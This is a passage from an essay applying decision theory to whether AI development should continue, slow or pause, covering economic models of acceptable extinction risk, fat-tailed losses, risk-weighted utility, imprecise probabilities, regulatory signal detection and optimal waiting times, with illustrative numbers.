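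That argument assumes that an ordinary future never becomes a very good one. If people who pause can still build safe AI a century later, an ordinary future is worth nearly as much as a very good one, so they would gain little by hurrying and could lose a great deal. People who care equally about future generations can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about whether it would end.

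Lasting collapse needs the same scrutiny, because it might also ruin the lives of a great many later people. Suppose collapse loses a fraction *k* of the value that extinction loses. In Table A's illustrative numbers, Pause has a chance of extinction 2 percentage points lower than Slow's, but a chance of collapse 6 points higher. It can therefore overtake Slow only if *k* is below one third. If collapse loses half as much as extinction, no value of *v* puts Pause first. A supporter of the pause who appeals to future generations has to explain why a permanent collapse would be much less bad for them than extinction.

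### Arguing about inputs

One person says that no benefit could justify a risk of extinction, and another says that the benefits of AI are too great to give up. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between these rules as stated. A *break-even* figure, the value of an input at which two options tie, gives them something more specific to disagree about.

Someone with a *v* of 200 would accept a 10% chance of extinction but no more. For this person, the illustrative probabilities give Slow a score of 68.5, Pause 64.9 and Continue 64.4. Each percentage point of probability moved from a very good future to extinction in the Slow column lowers Slow's score by 3 points, so Slow and Pause tie when the chance of extinction under Slow is 6.2% instead of 5%. The two people could then ask whether safety requirements would keep the risk below 6.2%. Nobody can measure a risk that precisely, but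 it is useful to know that the choice depends on such a small difference.

### How much risk growth could justify

The economist Charles Jones has worked out break-even risks from standard economic assumptions. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Jones uses a common formula for the wellbeing a person gets from consuming an amount *c* in a year:

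u(*c*) = ū + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log *c* when γ = 1.

Death has a value of 0, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount.

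In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. For the average American, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and gain less from extra money.

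| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the benefit is too small to justify using the AI at all under any of these values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk *δ* at the moment people adopt AI. If *U* stands for total future wellbeing, adopting it is worthwhile when

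(1 − *δ*) × *U*(with AI) > *U*(without AI).

The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI). Jones calculates it for several kinds of success:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth is hardly worth more than 10% growth when γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, is 2 or 3. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that people need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and that benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. In this model, dying of cancer and being killed by AI are equally bad for the person who dies.

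The high figures for a γ near 1 probably deserve little weight. Martin and Pindyck (2015) report in *Averting Catastrophes* that research in finance and macroeconomics puts γ between 2 and 5, or even higher. The median estimates of the risk in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers are 5–10%. If they are right, then at a γ of 2 the risk is too large to accept for growth alone but well below the 29% that longer lives could justify. The case for accepting it therefore depends heavily on whether Amodei is right that AI could soon cure most major diseases, and on whether people could get the same cures more safely a little later.

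Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and infinite wealth, a much lower discount rate (the rate at which later wellbeing loses weight) reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%. The model keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and the low discount rate gives that growth enormous value. Jones shows that the effect doesn't depend on endless population growth. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan would still justify a risk of up to 50%. But the 91% figure depends on setting the discount rate almost exactly where the value of the future with AI would become infinite, so it is poor evidence for taking a risk that large.

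These figures compare adopting AI with never adopting it. Jones points out that waiting might be better still if research could lower the risk in the meantime. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

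In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and estimates how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which money could remove. Spending a full year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of output.

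Jones then varies the assumptions in ten million simulations. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. The results are strong evidence that the world spends too little on AI safety. They support a pause less strongly, because the spending Jones models only uses up money, while a pause might also start a war or help a dictator.

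### When the expected loss has no limit

When γ is above 1, the value of Jones's formula has an upper limit but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this can make the expected loss from a catastrophe infinite, even though every possible loss is finite. This result, known as the *dismal theorem*, follows in four steps.

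1. Nobody knows exactly how the climate will respond to greenhouse gases. Scientists have to estimate both the likeliest response and how widely the possible responses are spread around it, and they have limited data for both.
2. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. If the spread were known, their probabilities might fall off very quickly, as in a bell curve. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives a *fat tail*, in which the probabilities fall off much more slowly. More data makes the tail thinner, but never thin enough to avoid the next two steps.
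3. For someone with a γ above 1, the harm grows very quickly as consumption falls. When γ is 2, each halving of consumption does twice as much harm as the one before.
4. The expected loss multiplies the harms by their probabilities and adds them up. If the harms grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum has no limit.

For example, suppose γ is 2, so that each further halving of consumption does about twice the harm of the previous one. If each halving is 40% as likely as the previous one, it contributes about 80% as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is 60% as likely, it contributes about 120% as much, and the total is infinite. In a fat tail of Weitzman's kind, each further halving eventually becomes almost as likely as the one before, so the total is infinite too.

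Weitzman's formal result concerns how much people should give up now to guarantee slightly more consumption in the future. If *Y* is the logarithm of future consumption, a little extra is worth an amount proportional to the average of *e*^(−γ*Y*). That average is finite if *Y* follows a bell curve but infinite if *Y* has a fat tail. Taken literally, the infinite value implies that people should give up almost everything now to guarantee a tiny amount of future consumption.

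Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions about the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. It fails if the tail is thin enough, or if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. He also argued, as Rendall reports, that a catastrophe would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage, and governments that stayed improbably complacent as the warning signs appeared. The last point is somewhat persuasive because people can change course as they learn more, but it is less persuasive for AI, where the first clear warning might come too late.

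Doubting Weitzman's view doesn't remove the problem either, because a government that gave the view only a 1% chance of being right would still face an infinite expected loss.

An infinite expected loss leads to the same deadlock as the catastrophe principle. If nobody can put a limit on the harm from either an AI takeover or a war over enforcing a pause, we can't calculate which is worse. Rendall also cites Nordhaus's objection that if existential risks were infinitely bad, it could be rational to fight a war now to prevent a barely visible shift of power in the distant future.

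Treating extinction as the worst outcome and as a finite loss sets a floor on how bad an outcome can be. This removes the deadlock, but the ranking of the options may depend on where the floor is. In Table A the floor is −*v*, and the illustrative ranking changes at *v* = 63 and again at *v* = 380. Phillips-Robins accepts that fat tails are a reason not to rely on the numbers alone, and wants agencies to give a full justification in words as well.

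### Several catastrophes at once

A government that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe also has pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change to deal with. Martin and Pindyck show that when precautions are expensive enough to make society noticeably poorer, taking every one whose benefit is greater than its cost can be a mistake.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption, and γ is 2. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. People would be willing to pay up to 40% to prevent one, so each precaution passes the usual test. But total welfare (higher is better) is −5 if people prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both. Paying for the first precaution leaves people so much poorer that giving up another 35% would hurt them more than the second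 catastrophe would.

The general rule is that benefits add but costs multiply. Let *B* be the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and *K* the cost, both measured in wellbeing. The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one that maximises

(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Starting with the most urgent catastrophe and working down the list can also go wrong. Suppose preventing one catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while preventing each of two others has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Anyone who could prevent only one should choose the first, for a score of 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37. The best result, 1.41, comes from preventing the two smaller ones and accepting the first.

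Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, using rough estimates they call speculative. With a γ of 2, society should prevent five of them but accept the risk of earthquakes and of a climate catastrophe. With a γ of 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, because an unlikely but very severe loss matters much more when γ is higher. Fat tails also cause trouble here, since their assumptions about the climate give a finite answer when γ is 4 but not when it is 5.

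The cost of a pause on AI depends on what else society is paying for. A pause that cost 1% of output could be judged almost on its own. One that gave up most of a decade's growth would leave less money for vaccines and disarmament, which ought to count against it. If AI would make other catastrophes easier to prevent, giving up that help also counts against a pause.

In their model, the presence of other dangers makes it more valuable to prevent any one of them, because people who expect to be poorer have more need of what they would save. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 40% to prevent one catastrophe but only 33% if it were the only one. With extinction, other dangers make it less valuable to prevent any one of them. If there were a 50% chance that a plague would kill everyone anyway, removing a 10% risk from AI would raise humanity's chance of survival by only 5 percentage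 points. A pause is therefore worth more if the world also deals with its other existential risks.

### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Expected value gives a one-percentage-point change in probability the same weight whether it affects the worst outcome or the best. Many people care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about improving their chance of the best. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that this can be rational, even for someone whose values already reflect how bad each outcome is. She gives the example of choosing between law school, which almost guarantees a decent career, and music school, which offers a small chance of a wonderful one. Two people could agree on the probability and value of every outcome and still reasonably choose differently.

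Buchak replaces expected value with *risk-weighted expected utility*. List an option's outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the chance of getting *x*ᵢ or something better. Then

REU = u(*x*₁) + r(*P*₂)[u(*x*₂) − u(*x*₁)] + … + r(*P*ₙ)[u(*x*ₙ) − u(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so the worse outcomes matter more. For Continue in Table A, the illustrative numbers give

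0 + 0.92² × 20 + 0.88² × 50 + 0.60² × 30 = 66.4.

Higher powers of *p* represent stronger aversion to risk:

| r(*p*) | Continue | Slow | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 80.4 | 78.5 | 70.9 |
| *p*² | 66.4 | 65.2 | 57.6 |
| *p*³ | 56.13 | 56.15 | 49.8 |
| *p*²⁰ | 7.7 | 12.0 | 12.8 |

Slow narrowly scores highest at *p*³, and Pause scores highest only when risk aversion is extreme. Buchak tentatively suggests that one can reasonably give the worse half of the possibilities up to about five times the weight of the better half. That corresponds to roughly *p*^2.5, where Continue still scores higher than Slow, 60.9 to 60.3. At *p*²⁰, the better half gets about a millionth of the weight, so the rule is very close to maximin. Buchak rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

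Moderate aversion to risk matters more when extinction has a negative value. With r(*p*) = *p*^2.5, Slow overtakes Continue at a *v* of about 10 instead of 63, and Pause overtakes Slow at about 148 instead of 380. So a cautious person can favour slowing down or pausing without thinking extinction is nearly as bad as a risk-neutral person would have to.

Aversion to risk favours the option with the lowest chance of very bad outcomes, which isn't necessarily the pause. In the illustrative table, Pause has the lowest chance of extinction but the highest chance of extinction or collapse. If collapse is as bad as extinction, so that both are worth 0, Pause comes last however averse to risk the chooser is, because it has the highest chance of the worst result and the lowest chance of the best. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than a loss of control over AI could use Buchak's rule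 to argue against pausing.

### Taking risks for people who can't be asked

Buchak thinks governments should be very averse to risk when their choices mainly affect future people. She argues that when you decide for someone else and don't know how they feel about risk, you should assume the strongest aversion to it that is still reasonable. For example, if you drive a carpool and find that the back seatbelts are broken, you should get your passengers' permission before driving them without seatbelts, but you don't need permission to be late because you stopped to repair them. Nobody knows how future people will feel about risk. There will be at least as many of them as there are people today, and they will bear the worst of climate change, so she concludes that climate policy should be very cautious.

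In one of her examples, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of a result worth 500. Strict limits cut the chance of disaster to 1%, but the good result is then worth 0. The expected value is −25 without limits and −100 with them, which favours unrestricted emissions. With r(*p*) = *p*^2.5, the scores are about −764 without limits and −248 with them, which clearly favours strict limits.

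Unlike the precautionary principle, Buchak's rule takes account of the downsides of precautions, and large enough downsides can outweigh a small reduction in risk. It also satisfies the conditions that Peterson used against precautionary rules, as long as every increase in *p* increases r(*p*). But Buchak admits that she can't explain why people may complain about an unwanted risk but not about a missed opportunity. This asymmetry is plausible in the carpool example, where the opportunity is arriving on time, but less convincing when the opportunity is a cure for cancer, since a patient who died waiting for it would have a serious complaint.

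Her climate example is also simpler than the choice about AI. She leaves open what to do when a policy might bring wonderful benefits to people now alive and terrible harm to future people, especially if the people now alive are willing to take risks. Continuing to develop AI could be such a policy. A pause could harm future people too, if it led to a collapse or a dictatorship that lasted for centuries, and nobody can ask them which risk they would rather take.

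## Comparing options when probabilities are known only within ranges

The expected values so far depend on single figures, such as the invented 8% chance of extinction under Continue, but nobody knows the real chance that precisely. AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment anywhere from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In a forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Average estimates also differ between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% beforehand, compared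 with 16.2% for the researchers.

One response is to choose a best guess for the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. The main worry, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe in *Tough enough?*, is that the policy that looks best on that guess may be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

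### Three rules for sets of probabilities

The alternative is to keep every assignment of probabilities that the evidence allows and calculate each option's expected value under all of them. An option then has a range of expected values instead of one. There are three main rules for comparing these ranges:

- *Gamma-maximin* picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. With a single probability assignment it is the same as maximising expected value, and with no information about probabilities it becomes ordinary maximin.
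- *Interval dominance* discards an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest.
- *E-admissibility* keeps an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one assignment in the set, and discards the rest.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares them using a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. You must take one of six bets:

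| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Interval dominance | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | Discards | Discards |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Keeps | Discards |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Keeps | Discards |

Gamma-maximin picks bet 5, which pays 2.35 however the coin lands. Interval dominance discards only bet 4. It keeps bet 6 even though bet 1 has a higher expected value at every probability from 28% to 70%, because the rule depends only on whether the two bets' ranges of expected value overlap.

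E-admissibility discards bet 6, but also the safe bet 5. Bet 2 is better than bet 5 if the chance of heads is below about 41%, and bet 3 is better if it is above 35%, so bet 5 is never the best. Discarding it is more reasonable than it may seem because, as Troffaes points out, you could choose at random instead, taking bet 2 with a 20% chance and bet 3 with an 80% chance. This has an expected value of 2.4 whatever the coin's bias, which is higher than bet 5's.

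### Table A with ranges

The coin behaves the same way whichever bet you take, but continuing or pausing AI development changes the chance of extinction. Each option in Table A therefore needs its own range. These ranges are invented, like the rest of the table. Under Continue, each extra percentage point of extinction replaces a point of the very good future, and under Slow and Pause it replaces a point of the ordinary future. The chance of lasting collapse stays fixed. If *e* is the percentage chance of extinction under each option, the results are:

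| Option | Chance of extinction | Expected value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2–20% | 88.4 − *e* | 68.4 to 86.4 |
| Slow | 2–12% | 82 − 0.7*e* | 73.6 to 80.6 |
| Pause | 1–10% | 73 − 0.7*e* | 66.0 to 72.3 |

Gamma-maximin selects Slow, because its lowest expected value, 73.6, is higher than that of any other option. Continue ranked first when each probability was a single figure. Interval dominance rules out only Pause, whose highest expected value, 72.3, is below Slow's lowest. E-admissibility also leaves Continue and Slow, because each has the highest expected value for some probabilities within the ranges. For example, if the chance of extinction under Slow is 5%, Continue is better only if its own chance is below 9.9%.

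These results assume that extinction is worth 0. If it is worth −*v*, as in the earlier calculations, the illustrative ranges spread out:

| *v* | Continue | Slow | Pause | Gamma-maximin | Interval dominance keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 to 86.4 | 73.6 to 80.6 | 66.0 to 72.3 | Slow | Continue and Slow |
| 100 | 48.4 to 84.4 | 61.6 to 78.6 | 56.0 to 71.3 | Slow | All three |
| 400 | −11.6 to 78.4 | 25.6 to 72.6 | 26.0 to 68.3 | Pause | All three |

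Interval dominance rules out Pause until *v* reaches about 12, and gamma-maximin selects Pause once *v* exceeds 380. Interval dominance never rules out Continue, no matter how large the loss from extinction is, because the risk under Continue might be only 2% while the risk is 12% under Slow and 10% under Pause.

That combination is hard to believe. If AI is difficult to control, the risk is probably high under both Continue and Slow, and a botched restart after a pause would be more dangerous too. Suppose instead that the three risks rise together, so that when one is halfway up its range, the others are too. With a *v* of 100, Slow then beats Pause by at least 5.6 points. E-admissibility discards Pause, but interval dominance keeps it, because interval dominance still compares Pause at its safest with Slow at its most dangerous. With a *v* of 2,900, which means accepting at most a 1% chance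 of extinction for a very good future, E-admissibility keeps only Pause, whereas it would keep all three options if the risks were unconnected. Finding out whether the risks rise and fall together may therefore be more useful than narrowing each range separately.

### When more than one option survives

A government that still has both Continue and Slow on its list could accept that neither is better, and may then reasonably choose on other grounds, such as which policy voters support or which is easier to carry out. This is different from a tie, which a small improvement to either option would break. Raising all of Slow's values by one point in the illustrative table would still leave both options on the list.

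Or it could apply a second rule to the remaining options. Stewart's proposal to put trade-offs before precaution amounts to using E-admissibility first, then gamma-maximin. In Table A, with the illustrative ranges and extinction worth 0, the first step leaves Continue and Slow, and the second picks Slow. The order matters in the coin example, where gamma-maximin alone picks bet 5 but the combined rule picks bet 3, because E-admissibility has already discarded bet 5.

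Stewart's rule is attractive because it prevents precaution from selecting an option that does badly on every reasonable view of the probabilities. It also defines when one option is "sufficiently" more likely than another to end in catastrophe, which is when the difference makes its lowest expected value worse than the other's. Stewart acknowledges the complaint that any strict order is too rigid. A much safer option may be worth choosing even when it narrowly fails the first step. Bet 5 is a mild example, since its expected value is at most about 0.5 below the best available.

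### Turning down free information

The remaining response is to learn more before choosing. I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected value with a single set of probabilities never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence first. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) use an example with two urns to show that this result fails for gamma-maximin.

Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will be drawn from. You can bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. The chance of black is 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average and you should take it.

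Now suppose someone offers to tell you which urn the coin selected before you decide whether to bet. Once you know, the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%, because that urn might hold any mixture. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3. Under gamma-maximin, you would refuse the bet and take 0, whichever urn you hear about. Since you can foresee this, you would pay up to 1 to avoid being told.

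E-admissibility does better, though not perfectly. It permits both betting and refusing after you learn which urn it is. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule always permits accepting free evidence, though it may also permit paying to avoid it. They think no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can improve on this. Stewart's combined rule shares gamma-maximin's fault. Its first step permits both choices and its second rejects the bet, so someone who follows it would also pay to avoid learning which urn it is.

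This is a serious flaw in a rule for governing AI, where learning more is one of the main reasons to slow down. Gamma-maximin doesn't always reject research, since a safety test that narrows the range of risk can lead to a better choice. The problem arises when new information replaces a confident estimate of an average with a particular case that people know little about. For example, a regulator might have a fair idea of the average risk across several training methods, then learn that a company is using one nobody has studied.

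### Wide ranges exclude very little

A common objection to E-admissibility is that it allows too much. It permits a policy that is best under just one unusual set of probabilities that fits the evidence, even if the policy is worse than an alternative under every other set. In a climate study that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a mixture of the two. Each policy is probably best under some set of probabilities that fits the evidence, so E-admissibility would allow all three. Gamma-maximin gives a definite answer, but it ranks policies using only the most pessimistic probabilities for each.

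Wide estimates of the risk from AI make this worse. If the chance of extinction under every option in Table A could be anywhere from one in a million to 37%, as in the forecasting tournament, none of the three options could be ruled out, even with extinction worth 0 and the other numbers unchanged. But people's opinions may spread over a different range from the one the evidence supports. Some of the forecasters may be wrong, and a range used for this purpose needs reasons for both of its ends. If good reasons still leave the range wide, the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

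Researchers on long-term policy often recommend *robust satisficing* instead, which means choosing the option that does well enough across the widest range of probabilities. Suppose the standard is an expected value of 75 in the illustrative version of Table A, with extinction worth 0. Slow meets it over 80% of its range of extinction risks, Continue over 63%, and Pause never does. If the standard is 78, however, Continue meets it over 47% of its range and Slow over only 37%, so the choice depends on a standard that someone has to set. Measuring how much of a range meets the standard also comes close to treating every point in the range as equally likely, but the ranges were used because nobody could supply such probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the same worry, though they think there may be an answer to it.

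### Red, amber and green lights

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, asks when a regulator should act at once and when it should wait for better evidence. Since 2013, industry groups in Europe have promoted the *innovation principle* as a complement to the precautionary principle. It holds that governments should take full account of how new rules would affect innovation. In their strong forms the two principles contradict each other, since the precautionary principle forbids a technology until it is proven safe, while the innovation principle allows it until there is a compelling case that it is harmful. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms are compatible, because both can be read to mean that regulators should consider both the harm from allowing a dangerous technology and the harm from restricting a safe one.

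His model comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study how to pick out a signal from noise. A technology is either harmful or harmless, and the regulator has an imperfect test. It can wrongly block a harmless technology or wrongly allow a harmful one. The best policy depends on the ratio

*R* = (chance it is harmless × cost of wrongly blocking it) / (chance it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it).

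Each cost is the extra cost compared with making the right decision. The regulator should block the technology if the test result is more than *R* times as likely from a harmful technology as from a harmless one. If *R* is tiny, almost any result would justify blocking, so the regulator should block without waiting for one (a red light). If *R* is huge, almost no result would justify blocking, so the regulator should allow the technology (a green light). In between, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

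How wide this amber zone is depends on how well the test separates harmful technologies from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this by *d*′, the gap between their average test results divided by the spread of results around each average. If the regulator is willing to ignore results with less than a 1% chance of occurring, his formulas give roughly these limits:

| Quality of the test (*d*′) | Red light | Amber light | Green light |
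|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless) | *R* below 1 | Never | *R* above 1 |
| 0.2 (poor) | *R* below 0.62 | 0.62 to 1.6 | *R* above 1.6 |
| 1 (fairly good) | *R* below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17 | *R* above 17 |

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that wrongly allowing it is 100 times as bad as wrongly blocking it. Then *R* is (0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 100) = 0.09. The light is amber if the test is fairly good but red if it is poor. So weak science is a reason to block a technology now if the likely harm is large, but to allow it if the likely harm is small. Kaivanto thinks this also helps to explain why debates become polarised. People who don't trust the science have no amber zone, so even a small disagreement about how bad each mistake would be can put them on opposite sides.

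The model also includes harm done by the remedy. When countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some were much more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. Such harm makes blocking a technology worse whether or not the technology is dangerous. In the example above, wrongly blocking did 1 unit of harm and wrongly allowing did 100. If the remedy itself does 20 units of expected harm, *R* rises to (0.9 × 21) / (0.1 × 80), or about 2.4. With a poor test, the light then goes straight from red to green. A pause that might start a war could have the same effect on the calculation.

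Kaivanto argues for waiting because the regulator can learn more in the meantime. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tries out a product on a small scale for a limited time, usually about six months, while the regulator watches. The small scale limits the damage if the product is harmful, which keeps *R* in the amber zone, and the company and the regulator both learn more about the costs. Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices in 2024. Waiting is more valuable if releasing the product can't be undone, because a release gives up the chance to decide later with a better test. That loss should be counted in the cost of wrongly allowing the product.

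The argument doesn't carry over easily to the most advanced AI. Kaivanto himself says putting general-purpose models in sandboxes on this reasoning would be an overreach, because they have so many possible uses, including malicious ones, that nobody can list the downsides. A small trial also offers little protection against the system escaping from it.

He also accepts that rival groups would dispute every number in the model, which uses a single probability of harm. In the first illustrative example, if that probability could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, *R* would range from 0.99 down to 0.04. Even with a fairly good test, the light could then be amber or red, and the regulator would again need a rule for choosing between policies that are each best under some of the probabilities.

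## Deciding when to go ahead and how long to wait

Kaivanto's amber light means that a regulator should wait, but it doesn't specify for how long. Most proposed pauses are meant to be temporary. Even the long halt that Scher and colleagues want would end once developers could build superintelligence safely. Table A doesn't show this, because it has a single column of invented numbers for Pause, whether the pause lasts six months or sixty years. Anyone who expects development to resume has to decide when the danger will have fallen far enough to restart.

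### State risk and step risk

Delay affects two kinds of danger differently. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes both in terms of *hazard*, the current chance per month or year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. *State risk* builds up the longer a situation lasts, such as the world having nuclear weapons or a poorly controlled AI system in use. *Step risk* comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a model stronger than any before it, and depends on how far developers go rather than how long they take.

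A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year. The chance of a catastrophe during that year is slightly lower, about 11% (1 − e^(−0.12)), because it can happen only once.

Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and does not by itself reduce step risk. A pause stops the steps, but state risk continues, including the risk from AI systems already in use. Any benefit from either has to come from what people do with the extra time, mainly research that makes later steps less dangerous.

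Whether to delay superintelligence depends on how fast waiting reduces the risk from AI, as well as how large that risk is. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. This comparison can mislead, because if superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone and no research can lower it, a delay only prolongs our exposure to the other risks.

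### Binder's condition

A simple model that Binder published in 2021 shows how to make the comparison. Catastrophe here means human extinction or the lasting collapse of civilisation, and survival means avoiding both. Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Safety research lowers *p* at a rate of *k* a year. Until the launch, people face a background hazard of *m* a year from everything else, and a successful launch ends that hazard. To survive, humanity has to get through the wait and then the launch, so the chance of survival after waiting *t* years is

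e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*).

Waiting slightly longer has a benefit and a cost. The chance of a successful launch rises at a rate of *k* × *p*. But there is a chance *m* a year that a catastrophe comes first, which would waste the 1 − *p* chance of success that people already had. Waiting therefore pays as long as *kp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*), and the best time to launch is when

*k* × *p* / (1 − *p*) = *m*.

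Suppose *p* starts at 20%, *k* is 10% and *m* is 0.5%. The left side starts at 10% × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2.5% a year, five times the background hazard. It falls to 0.5% when *p* reaches about 4.8%, which takes about 14 years. Waiting until then to launch gives about an 89% chance of survival, compared with 80% for launching immediately.

The pause itself could be dangerous, perhaps because countries threaten one another over enforcing it. If this raises *m* to 2%, the best wait falls to under two years and improves the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point. Waiting 14 years would cut the chance of survival to about 71%, compared with 80% from launching immediately. If *m* is above 2.5%, any wait lowers the chance of survival.

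The table shows how much the answer depends on both rates. All the cases are illustrative and start with a launch risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in launch risk (*k*) | Background hazard (*m*) | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 14 years | 4.8% | 89% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.8 years | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 0.5% | None | 20% | 80% |
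| 5% | 0.5% | 16 years | 9% | 84% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 6 years | 1% | 96% |

Carlsmith roughly estimates the background hazard from existential dangers other than AI at 0.1%. With that figure, the best wait is 30 years, but he seriously doubts that any agreement could hold for decades. In the last three rows, the best wait is longest when research makes moderate progress, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

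The model leaves out the risk that starting a pause might itself carry, such as a war if a country refuses inspectors. In the 14-year example, a one-off risk of about 10% would cancel the whole benefit of pausing. The model also leaves out the possibility that superintelligence would not end every other danger. If it removed only half of the 0.5% background hazard, there would be less reason to hurry, and the best wait would rise from 14 years to 21.

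The rate of safety progress is the hardest input to estimate. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The rate also depends on how the pause is designed. Moving chips and researchers from building stronger models to safety work would raise *k*, whereas a ban on all large training runs might lower it. A supporter of a long pause therefore has to argue both that AI is dangerous and that safety research will do well during the pause.

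### Waiting when only people now alive count

Bostrom uses a similar model in his 2026 paper but considers only people now alive, who have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it goes well. The longer figure assumes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

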